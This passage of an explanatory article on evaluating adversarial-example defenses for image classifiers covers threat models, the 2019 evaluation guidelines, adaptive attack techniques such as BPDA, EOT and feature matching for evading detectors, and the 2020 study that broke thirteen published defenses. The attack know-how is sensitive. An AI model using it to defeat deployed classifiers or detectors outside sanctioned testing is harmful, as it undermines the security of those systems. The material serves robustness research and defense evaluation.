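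They also argued that the robustness was real. Attacks on their model produced changes that a person could recognize, such as features of the attacker's target class, and they proposed that a model with this property will usually be robust. Zhang and colleagues point out that this inference fails for ME-Net, an earlier defense. Attacks on ME-Net also produced interpretable perturbations, yet an adaptive attack left it with little robustness.

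The first version of Zhang's re-evaluation, in November 2024, reported near-zero accuracy for the defense. Fort could not reproduce the attack with his own code. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the difference to an error in how the attack ran PGD in rounds. It limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change was about 16/255 after two rounds and about 31/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after twenty. Two of the attack's authors acknowledged the error within days.

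The corrected version of February 2025 also included results from a second team, which had attacked the defense independently. The defense combined predictions from the network's layers using an unusual rule that masked gradients. Both teams replaced this rule with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on the simpler model, and used them on the real one. One of these attacks, a version of PGD, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over the defense's random draws lowered it to about 28%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11%.

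| Who measured it, and how | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack, no adversarial training | about 72% | about 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack, model from the public code | 62% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, adaptive attacks on the same model | 11% | 14% |
| Fort, adaptive attack on a stronger model | no figure | over 20% |

The two teams' separate attacks agreed to within about three percentage points on each dataset, so another bug of the same size is unlikely. Fort still considers the remaining robustness meaningful. He objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a demonstration model, and he calls his own figure of over 20% preliminary. The two sides disagree about a few percentage points on CIFAR-100, but both results are close to or below half of the 48% that AutoAttack gave. Neither result shows how robust the adversarially trained versions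 are, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models.

Fort also objects to the budget. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled his model within 8/255. The model labeled a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Given a short list of classes to choose from, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If a change alters what people see, counting the model's answer as an error is unfair. However, two hand-picked images cannot show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial examples had changes a person could interpret.

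Fort found the bug because he had a reason to doubt the result, just as outsiders had found the faults in other people's defenses. Zhang and colleagues thanked him and corrected their PGD attack. It now saves its finished images to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original defense and data.

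## What must a robustness claim state?

Fort could prove that the first attack on his defense was faulty because both sides had accepted a budget of 8/255 and the attack exceeded it. If a designer claims only that a model resists adversarial examples, nobody can settle whether an attack counts. An attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and count the new label as a mistake, which would "break" any classifier. Or the designer could dismiss every successful attack by saying that the claim was about some other kind. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

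A defense needs a threat model even if nobody expects an attack. Some researchers look for adversarial examples to learn how badly a system could fail by accident. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A deliberate search for the worst input has a better chance, but it needs a threat model that defines which inputs it may cover.

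### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers by whether they want to disrupt a system's service, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. Adversarial examples are used to cause wrong answers, but a designer still has to say which wrong answers matter. The designer of a malware filter may care only about harmful programs that pass as harmless. Getting a harmless program blocked would then not count as a successful attack, so an accuracy figure that mixes the two kinds of error is hard to interpret.

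An attacker with unlimited capabilities could corrupt the model's weights or replace the input entirely, so the threat model must limit what the attacker can do. For images, designers usually choose a norm and a budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed values, may be better for inputs made of yes-or-no features. For malware, the size of the change may not matter, as long as the altered program still does its damage. Designers should also state what the attacker can control. An attacker can usually set an image's pixels directly, but may not know how a malware filter turns a program into numbers.

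Designers can report accuracy within a fixed budget, or the average distance to the nearest adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\neq y}\|x'-x\|\Big]$$

For the two-pixel image (0.60, 0.50), this distance is 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083 in the ℓ∞ norm, because the logit starts at 0.5 and a budget of ε can lower it by 6ε. The classifier withstands a budget of 0.08 on this image but not one of 0.10.

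Percentages also need a stated denominator, because some researchers count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 80% of test inputs correctly and an attack fools it on half of those, its accuracy under attack is 50% by that count but 40% over all test inputs.

The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box access, and Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box. A gray-box attacker might know the network's design but not its weights, or know both but not the training data. Designers who assume black-box access should say how many queries the attacker may make and whether the system returns probabilities or only a label.

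### What may a defender keep secret?

Carlini and colleagues assume that even an attacker with black-box access knows how the defense works. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, published by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. In modern encryption, for example, anyone may study the algorithm and only the key is secret. Relying on attackers not to learn the design is called security through obscurity.

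A defender may still keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it.

A defense that draws new random numbers for every input meets both conditions. The attacker may know the distribution, but each draw replaces the last, and old draws reveal nothing about the next one.

A fixed random number added to the output fails the second condition. Suppose the defender of the two-pixel classifier secretly adds 0.30 to every logit. The attacker has a copy of the classifier without the secret number and calculates that the image (0.60, 0.50) should score 0.50. The real system returns 0.80, so the secret is 0.30. The defender can easily pick a new number, but one more query will reveal that too.

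A secret can meet both conditions and still be ineffective. The random resizing defense from the 2018 ICLR papers drew new values for each image, but attackers reduced its accuracy to 0% without knowing those values in advance.

### When does an attack count as a break?

The attacker has to stay within the threat model too. Suppose designers claim robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and someone fools their model with changes of up to 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, more than three times the limit. Carlini and colleagues do not count such a result as a break, since the designers never claimed to stop that attack, but they consider it useful because it shows that the defense may have limited practical value.

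The threat model can limit how the attacker changes the input, but not which method the attacker uses to search for a successful change. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Designers who tested their defense with 100 steps therefore can't dismiss a white-box attack for using 1,000.

Designers could make almost any defense look successful by claiming very little. Carlini and colleagues ask them to justify the attacker's budget and, if the purpose is security, to describe a realistic attacker. Researchers dispute whether the usual threat models describe one. Designers who claim that a defense improves robustness in general should also test it on rotated images and common kinds of image corruption, without training the model on those tests.

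### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and his eight colleagues came from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. They included people known for breaking defenses, such as Carlini and Athalye, and people who had designed them, such as Papernot and Mądry.

Their guidelines replaced a shorter list from *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which Carlini (2018) wrote after a conference talk. They expected the most common mistakes to change over time, so they put the source file online and invited other researchers to improve it. The checklist has three tiers.

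| Tier | Where it applies | Examples of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Common severe flaws | Nearly every evaluation; one error can invalidate the whole claim | No precise threat model, no adaptive attack, no clean accuracy, no code or trained model |
| Common pitfalls | Many evaluations, but not for some large categories of defense | Several nearly identical attacks, comparison with a defense that others have already broken |
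| Special-case pitfalls | A smaller share of evaluations | No test of the model with the defense's components removed, a new attack never tried on a model known to be weak |

The first item on the list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues describe the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think some completely ineffective defenses would probably satisfy every item, and they point out that some of the strongest defenses, including the one by Mądry's team, do not. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaws in several broken defenses they knew of. A reviewer therefore has reason to ask about a missing item, but satisfying every item doesn't show that the attacks were any good.

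### What should designers report?

Clean accuracy matters because a defense often causes mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose an undefended model correctly classifies 95% of clean inputs and none of the attacked ones, while a defended model correctly classifies 87% of clean inputs and 46% of attacked ones. If attackers have altered a share q of all inputs, the defended model makes fewer mistakes only when 46q > 8(1 − q), that is, when q exceeds about 15%. If a mistake on an attacked input is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.17%. Carlini and colleagues make the same point without numbers, saying that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very rare and the mistakes they cause do little harm.

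A claim about a detector must state both the share of adversarial inputs it catches and the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly rejects, since a detector that rejects everything catches every adversarial example. Both figures depend on how suspicious an input must be before the detector rejects it, a threshold its designers choose. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one share against the other for every threshold. The AUC that Shan and colleagues reported for their honeypot is the area under this curve. The detector by Metzen and colleagues that caught 81% of adversarial images and rejected 28% of ordinary ones gives only one point on such a curve. That point doesn't show how many adversarial images the detector would catch for someone who can tolerate only 1% false rejections.

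Designers should also list the attacks they ran with all their settings, or hyperparameters, above all the number of steps. Different settings can change an attack's success rate by a factor of ten. Designers should explain how they chose the settings as well, so that readers can tell how far they adapted each attack to the defense. (The guidelines also include sanity tests for detecting faulty attacks.)

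Designers who compare a new defense with an earlier one should use the earlier defense's accuracy under the strongest known attack. If its designers reported 99% and a later attack lowered that to 80%, the correct figure is 80%. They should also test the new defense against equally serious attacks. In 2018 Carlini complained that papers usually compared a new defense's accuracy under existing attacks with an older defense's accuracy under adaptive ones. If those figures are 90% and 10%, the 80-point difference does not show that the new defense is better.

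Carlini and colleagues regard the code as the definitive description of a defense, because a conference paper rarely has room for every detail. They also ask designers to release the trained model that produced the published results and a one-line command that runs the whole defense on a single input. Designers usually care more about code that processes a full test set quickly, but an outsider checking a result needs code that is simple and correct. Releasing the exact model also prevents arguments like the one between Fort and Zhang's team over which model to attack.

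### Combining the results of several attacks

Most evaluators run more than one attack, so they have to decide how to combine the results. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model classifies input x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. Carlini and colleagues ask for the per-example result:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x))$$

This counts an input as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. Some evaluators instead average over the inputs first and report the lowest accuracy under any one attack:

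$$\min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ f(a(x))$$

The order matters when the attacks succeed on different inputs. Suppose there are ten inputs, and attack A breaks inputs 1 to 5 while attack B breaks inputs 4 to 8.

| | Inputs 1–3 | Inputs 4–5 | Inputs 6–8 | Inputs 9–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Attack B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |
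| Worst case per input | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 20% |

The lower figure, 20%, is the better estimate, because robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed change to each input, and a white-box attacker can run both attacks and use whichever works. Even 20% is only an upper bound, since a third attack might break input 9 or 10.

Reporting each attack separately can also make the weaker of two defenses look stronger. Suppose attack A breaks inputs 1 to 5 on a second defense, and attack B breaks inputs 1 to 6. The second defense's lowest accuracy under either attack is 40%, which looks worse than the first defense's 50%. But if an input counts as correct only when it survives both attacks, the second defense still has 40% accuracy, while the first has 20%.

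Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often gives a result very close to the per-example result. That may be why they put this item in the lowest tier of their checklist.

### What do NIST and the conferences ask for?

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and sets no legal standard, but it agrees with the 2019 guidelines on the main point. Vassilev and colleagues want evaluators to test defenses against strong adaptive attacks, and designers to try to break their own defenses. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, and say the difficulty explains many of the weak evaluations. They call for standardized benchmarks because papers use different assumptions and methods, which routinely makes their results impossible to compare. They also want evaluators to plot accuracy and robustness together, because a new defense may improve one while worsening the other. They acknowledge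 that this can make two defenses harder to compare, since neither may be better on both measures.

Their definition of a white-box attack includes adaptive attacks. This is reasonable as a description of what the attacker knows, but full access alone does not make an attack adaptive.

Conferences may require much less. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. The checklist has sixteen questions on topics such as limitations, experimental settings, code and ethics, but none mentions threat models or adaptive attacks. The closest is the question on limitations, where NeurIPS encourages authors to point out any strong assumptions. Answering "no" to the question about sharing code is generally not grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for language-processing conferences, based its own checklist largely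 on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and two others.

The NeurIPS form has to suit every kind of machine-learning paper, so it understandably leaves out security testing. A designer could complete it honestly without having run an adaptive attack, though reviewers can still ask for one. Authors do have to say whether they report error bars or similar information, while the 2019 checklist has no item on statistical uncertainty. This information matters when an attack is too slow to run on a full test set, as with the tailored attacks by Zhang and colleagues, who used 100 images.

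## How is an attack tailored to a defense?

The 2019 guidelines tell designers to run an adaptive attack but cannot specify which one, because that depends on the defense. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues described how they developed each of their thirteen attacks, including ideas that failed. They first read each defense's paper, looking for reasons it might still be vulnerable, and then read the code. Next they formed a hypothesis, wrote a loss based on it, chose a method to maximize that loss, and used what they learned from each attempt to plan the next.

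An attacker often learns more from a defense's code than from the theory behind it. The training procedure may be complicated, but the attacker only has to beat the rule the finished system uses to label an input.

Suppose a designer notices that adversarial images are fragile, since a little random noise usually restores the right label. The designer builds a detector that adds noise to each image and rejects the image if its label changes. The detector relies on every adversarial image being fragile, but the designer has seen only those that existing attacks produce.

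Suppose the winning logit leads the runner-up by 3 to 8 on ordinary images, and the noise can change this lead by up to 2. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave the wrong class ahead by only 0.1, so the noise often reverses this lead and the detector rejects the image. The attacker guesses that a larger lead would survive the noise and tests this by letting PGD keep running, which raises the lead to 30. The noise no longer changes the label, but the detector still rejects the image. The attacker searches the code and finds a line that rejects any lead above 9. On the next attempt, the attacker stops PGD at a lead of 5, and the image passes both checks.

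Some real detectors have relied on traits that are common in images from existing attacks but that an attacker can avoid. Tramèr and colleagues found that most existing attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary between two classes or classified with unusually high confidence. Both kinds are easy to detect, but an attacker can aim for something in between.

Each attempt on the invented detector changed only one thing, so each failure had few possible causes. Tramèr and colleagues also kept their attacks as close as they could to ordinary gradient descent, and these attacks were always simpler than the adaptive attacks the defenses' designers had tried. They made simplicity their general rule and grouped their other tactics into six themes.

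| Theme | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Add a step to the attack only when a simpler attack has failed |
| Full defense | Attack the whole system, including any preprocessing, or a function close to it |
| Important parts | Find the components that decide the outcome and target those |
| Objective | Choose a goal that makes the attack easier, such as one particular wrong class |
| Consistent loss | Make sure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack |
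| Optimization method | Try other algorithms and settings, including attacks that need no gradient |
| Adversarial training | Train against a strong adaptive attack, because a model trained against a weak one will not resist stronger ones |

Which of these an attacker needs depends on why ordinary PGD fails.

### Components without a usable gradient

PGD computes each gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get the output. The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of the layers. If one layer rounds its input, its slope is zero almost everywhere, which makes the gradient zero there too.

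Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, for this problem. The attacker keeps the real component g in the forward pass, but in the backward pass uses the slopes of a smooth function that behaves much like g. If g is a filter that barely changes the image, the smooth function can be the identity, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1:

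$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker filters the image, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient to change the unfiltered one. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

Deleting the component is simpler, and it worked on the two-pixel classifier with the rounded logit because the rounding hardly changed anything. Deletion can fail when the rounding is coarser. For example, suppose a one-pixel image has value 0.50, the budget is 0.08, and the classifier outputs A up to 0.52 and B above that. The defense rounds the pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying it.

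An attacker who deletes the rounding and stops when the label changes might end at 0.53, which the real defense rounds to 0.5 and still labels A. With BPDA, the forward pass includes the rounding, so the attacker sees that 0.53 has failed and continues to 0.56, which the defense rounds to 0.6 and labels B. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the component in both passes on real defenses, the attack stopped working entirely on one and became many times less effective on another.

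BPDA can also fail if the attacker chooses a poor substitute. Suppose a defense turns each image into its negative, so that a value v becomes 1 − v, and then rounds it. An attacker who substitutes the identity gets a slope of 1 where the true trend is −1, and so moves every pixel the wrong way. Substituting 1 − v would work. Before using the identity, an attacker should check that the component's output is close to its input. Attackers commonly assume this, but Tramèr and colleagues found one defense for which it was false.

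Some components have no good differentiable substitute. If a defense accepts or rejects images based on a checksum of their pixels, a tiny change to one pixel can produce a completely different checksum, so no smooth function can approximate the checksum. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on functions that are already almost differentiable.

Other components don't need BPDA. Some filters have usable gradients, and the attacker only has to rewrite these filters in a software library that computes gradients automatically. A component may also return its input unchanged. For example, taking the exponential of a number and then the logarithm returns the original number, but the exponential of 1,000 is too large for a computer's standard number format, so the gradient calculation fails. The attacker can delete both operations without changing the function.

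A very long computation causes a different problem. Suppose a defense replaces each two-pixel image with the nearest one whose values add up to 1.10. It finds that image through thousands of small search steps. When the attacker works back through those steps, the slopes may shrink to almost zero or become extremely large.

The attacker can avoid the search by considering only images that the defense would leave unchanged, a technique that Athalye and colleagues call reparameterization. Here those images all have the form (t, 1.10 − t). The logit $z_A = 4x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.9$ then becomes 6t − 3.1, and lowering t from 0.60 to 0.50 gives the familiar adversarial image (0.50, 0.60). This works only if the search leaves such images unchanged, and an imprecise search may move them.

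### Randomness

A randomized defense gives the attacker a different gradient on every run, so the attacker usually averages the gradient over many runs. This method comes from research on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made objects that fool a classifier from many angles by averaging the gradient over randomly chosen views of the object, with new views at each step. The classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

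This technique, expectation over transformation or EOT, works for any random component. If $f_r$ is the model with random draw r, the attacker raises the average loss by following the average gradient, which n fresh draws can estimate:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

Suppose a defense has two networks and picks one at random for each input, the first 40% of the time and the second 60%. For one pixel, the slope of the loss is +3 in the first network and −1 in the second. The average slope is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6, so the attacker should make the pixel brighter.

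PGD with a single draw per step uses only the sign of the slope. It darkens the pixel 60% of the time, so over many steps the pixel drifts toward the bottom of its allowed range. Running PGD ten times and averaging the finished images doesn't fix this, because most of them will have drifted the same wrong way. Averaging the gradients before each step works much better. With 10 draws per step, PGD moves the pixel in the right direction 83% of the time, and with 40 draws about 96%. The designers of one of the thirteen defenses had averaged finished attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues got a much stronger result by averaging gradients.

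EOT does not correct a badly chosen loss. Against the hypothetical detector that rejects leads above 9, PGD with EOT would find an image that keeps its label under the noise, but it would still raise the lead to 30, so the detector would reject the image.

The attacker must also decide what counts as success, because a randomized defense may label the same image differently each time. If a defense mislabels even an unmodified image 5% of the time, someone who submits it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one wrong label. To avoid counting such chance errors as successes, Athalye and colleagues checked two of their attacks under a stricter rule that required the model to be wrong ten times out of ten.

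When an attack on a randomized defense fails, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding the random draw fixed and trying again. If the attack still fails, the randomness was probably not the problem, and the attacker should look for a mistake in the attack. If it succeeds, the attacker can gradually bring the randomness back.

### Jagged losses

The gradient describes the loss only at a single point. If the loss has many tiny ups and downs, the gradient may show nothing about its overall direction.

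Suppose the defender of the two-pixel classifier adds a small zigzag to the logit of A. As the first pixel brightens, the zigzag alternately rises and falls by 0.01 over each 0.001 of brightness, so its slope is +10 or −10. Without the zigzag, the logit's slope is 4. The attacker now measures 14 or −6, and the sign is wrong half the time.

The attacker can average the gradient over many points around the image, reached by adding random noise δ:

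$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_j), y), \qquad \delta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The zigzag's slopes cancel out, so the average is close to 4. Tramèr and colleagues used this method against a defense designed to have a jagged loss, with 20,000 noisy points per step.

Averaging gradients doesn't work on every jagged loss. Suppose a logit has a true slope of 4 with respect to a pixel, and the defender adds a sawtooth that falls by 0.01 over each distance of 0.001 and then jumps back up. The gradient never includes the jumps, so the measured slope is −6 wherever it exists, and so is the average. The attacker has to compare the logit at two points that are farther apart. If the attacker moves the pixel 0.05 up and 0.05 down, the true slope makes the two logits differ by 0.40, and the sawtooth can change that difference by at most 0.01. The estimated slope is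 therefore between 3.9 and 4.1.

Score-based attacks estimate gradients from a model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend several, including SPSA, which can work when the loss is rough but has many settings that are hard to tune.

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The best-known example, the Boundary Attack, starts from an image that the model gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. It proposes small random moves toward the original and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. On the two-pixel classifier, it could start from (0.30, 0.80), which gets the label B, and move toward (0.60, 0.50). The sawtooth would hardly affect the attack, because it can change the label only where the logit is within 0.01 of zero.

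These attacks are slow. Carlini and colleagues say black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Randomized defenses are a particular problem for existing gradient-free attacks because the output may change even when the image does not.

Attacking through a substitute model takes little effort but is unreliable. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they typically can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

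### Detectors

The hypothetical noise detector was easy to evade because it measured only how far the largest logit exceeded the others. A more careful designer might compare all of an input's logits with those of ordinary images.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird, and a typical dog photograph has logits of (1, 6, 0). An attacker changes a cat photograph with PGD and stops when "dog" leads by 5. PGD has pushed the cat logit far down in the process, so the logits are now (−8, 6, 1). The lead is normal, but no ordinary dog photograph has a cat logit of −8, so the detector rejects the image.

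The attacker could add a second term to the loss for evading the detector, but would then have to balance the two terms. Feature matching avoids this. The attacker picks an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and makes the altered image produce the same numbers inside the network:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|\phi(x') - \phi(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers at a chosen layer, which may be the logits. If the attacker matches the dog photograph's logits, (1, 6, 0), exactly, the classifier outputs "dog". A detector that uses only the logits must give the same result for the altered cat as for the real dog. If the detector uses an earlier layer, the attacker has to match that layer. Sabour and colleagues invented the method, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) calls these attacks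 feature adversaries.

The attacker also has to choose which image to imitate. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a defense that compares a model's internal representation of an image with its representations of the training images. The designers tested it by altering each image to imitate the image from another class whose representation was already closest. The attack worked on 70.0% of images in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but on only 19.6% of MNIST digits, even though the attack on MNIST had a larger budget.

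An exact match may be impossible within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues expect feature matching to work poorly on adversarially trained models, because earlier research found that small changes to an image rarely make such a model's logits match those of another class. A detector that adds noise is also harder to fool, since two images with the same logits may react differently to noise. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one such detector by applying EOT to the matching loss, so that the logits matched on average over the noise.

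### Defenses with many parts

Some defenses combine several networks, scores and checks. An attack on all of them at once may fail for many reasons, so it helps to find out which parts determine the label.

Suppose a defense computes three terms for each class, adds them up and picks the class with the highest total. An attacker prints the terms for an image whose true class is A:

| Term | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
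|---|---|---|---|
| How well the defense can redraw the image | −120.3 | −120.1 | −0.2 |
| How typical the image is | −45.0 | −45.2 | 0.2 |
| How well the label fits | −0.1 | −9.0 | 8.9 |
| Total | −165.4 | −174.3 | 8.9 |

The first two terms are the largest, but they are nearly the same for both classes. Almost all of A's lead comes from the label term, so the attacker can run PGD on that term alone. Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in a real defense, where only one of four terms mattered.

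An attacker can target one part of a defense and still follow the advice to attack the full defense. They can leave a term out of the loss if it hardly affects the result, but must always test the finished images on the complete system. Preprocessing usually has to stay in the attack because it changes the image that every later part receives.

Removing components and attacking what is left can also show where a defense's robustness comes from. If the attack still fails without the components meant to provide security, Carlini and colleagues suspect that something else is interfering with it, but the remaining network may itself be robust. Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing from one defense and found that the classifier was moderately robust by itself, apparently because its designers had trained it on images with many pixels missing.

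### Consistent losses

Even a perfect optimizer will fail if it maximizes the wrong thing. Suppose a classifier gives a cat photograph scores of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", and the attacker tries to maximize the highest wrong score, currently 3. The attacker could do this by raising all three scores by 5, to 11, 8 and 6. The highest wrong score is then 8, but the classifier still outputs "cat".

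A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The margin loss subtracts the true class's score from the highest wrong score:

$$L(x', y) = \max_{i\neq y} s_i(x') - s_y(x')$$

It stays at −3 when all the scores rise by 5, and it becomes positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score. This solves the problem for an ordinary classifier.

Suppose the defense also rejects any image whose highest score is below 5. Scores of (2, 3, 1) give a margin of 1, but the defense rejects the image because its highest score is 3. Scores of (4.8, 5.2, 1) give a smaller margin of 0.4, but the defense accepts the image and labels it a dog. The margin loss is therefore not consistent for this defense.

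Tramèr and colleagues repaired a similar loss by choosing a target class t and working in two stages:

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} s_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} s_i(x') & \text{while this lead is below } \kappa \\ s_t(x') & \text{after that} \end{cases}$$

Here κ is a small positive number, say 0.5. With "dog" as the target, the attack might first reach scores of (3.5, 4, 1), which put "dog" ahead by 0.5, and then raise the dog score above 5. If the lead falls below κ again, the attack returns to the first stage. The attacker repeats the procedure with "bird" as the target and keeps any image that succeeds.

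A multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn. This also helps when the loss is already consistent, as *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows with an example like the following. The attacker may change one pixel by δ, up to 0.10 in either direction. The dog score minus the cat score is −1 + 8δ, and the bird score minus the cat score is −1 − 15δ. Brightening the pixel fully still leaves the dog score 0.2 below the cat score, but darkening it fully raises the bird score to 0.5 above the cat score, so the attack succeeds.

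PGD on the margin loss moves toward whichever wrong class is currently closer. From a random start above the pixel's original value, it brightens the pixel and gets stuck at −0.2. It succeeds only from starts below the original value. Half of random starts are below it, so two random starts give a 75% chance of success. A multi-targeted attack uses one start to target "dog" and one to target "bird", and always succeeds.

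Gowal and colleagues prove that for linear models, a multi-targeted attack with at least one start per wrong class always finds the best perturbation within an ordinary norm budget. In their test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could break, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and they could construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better. The multi-targeted attack also takes more computation when there are many classes, so they suggest trying only the wrong classes with the highest scores.

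Experiments on deep networks also suggest that attackers should try more than one loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching from cross-entropy to another loss partway through an attack lowered measured accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points on average, depending on the second loss.

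An attack can still succeed with an inconsistent loss. Suppose three networks vote between A and B, and the attacker maximizes the average probability of B. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 average 0.40, and B wins by two votes to one. Probabilities of 0.45 from all three networks have a higher average, but B gets no votes. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this flaw but tried averaging on a real voting defense anyway, because it was the simplest loss they could think of. It reduced the defense's accuracy to 1.5%.

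## How were thirteen published defenses broken in 2020?

Tramèr and colleagues applied these techniques to thirteen published defenses in 2020. The team included Carlini, Mądry, and Wieland Brendel, a co-inventor of the Boundary Attack.

### How the study was done

All thirteen defenses had passed peer review at a leading conference, either ICLR, NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Tramèr and colleagues say they chose them "for illustrative and pedagogical purposes". They wanted defenses that covered a wide range of strategies and whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. That makes the thirteen a more demanding sample than the detectors of 2017.

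Tramèr and colleagues wrote up every defense they examined, including those they only weakened, so the list omits none that resisted their attacks. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested dropping some of the thirteen to leave room for a fuller analysis of the rest, but the published paper covers them all.

The attacks ran on the designers' own code, so it is unlikely that a faulty reimplementation made a defense look weaker than it was.

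Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. Twelve teams replied and accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not answer. These replies are useful evidence because the designers had good reason to look for and point out any mistake, such as the one Fort later found in the attack on his defense.

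Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) partly checked these results in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They altered defended networks so that an adversarial example certainly existed near each image, then ran the designers' original attacks on them. Their sample included six of the thirteen defenses from 2020. On five of those six, the original attack missed too many of the planted examples to pass the test. Tramèr, Carlini and Brendel worked on both studies, so the later one used a different method but did not come from an independent team.

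### The thirteen results

The table shows the figure the designers claimed, followed by an arrow and the figure after the new attack. Percentages are accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless otherwise noted. An asterisk marks rows where the claim and the result use different budgets. For two defenses, the table gives a minimum drop in accuracy, which Zimmermann and colleagues report for every defense they re-tested.

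| Defense | How it works | Weak point of the designers' test | Claim and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | Relied on gradients that the defense makes useless | 13.1% → 0%; with adversarial training 50.0% → 0.16% (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects images whose logits shift unusually when noise is added | Attacks did not imitate the logits of ordinary images | Detection rate 71.4% → 0% (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
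| Generative classifiers | Models what images of each class look like and picks the best fit | Attacked a sum of four terms when one decided the label | Circumvented |
| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | Keeps only the strongest frequencies in the image | Did not follow the gradient through the filter | Claim for 55 changed pixels; the attack changed a median of 14.8 (ℓ0)* |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | Used a loss that suited the defense badly | Accuracy at least 12% lower (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
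| Error Correcting Codes | Gives each class a code and picks the class whose code fits best | Computed gradients through numerically unstable steps | Accuracy at least 12% lower (ℓ∞, 8/255) |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes | Ran PGD with poor settings | 48.4% → 0% (ℓ∞, 0.01) |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | Attacked the predicted label instead of the true one | 13.55% at 0.1 → 1.5% at 0.031 (ℓ∞)* |
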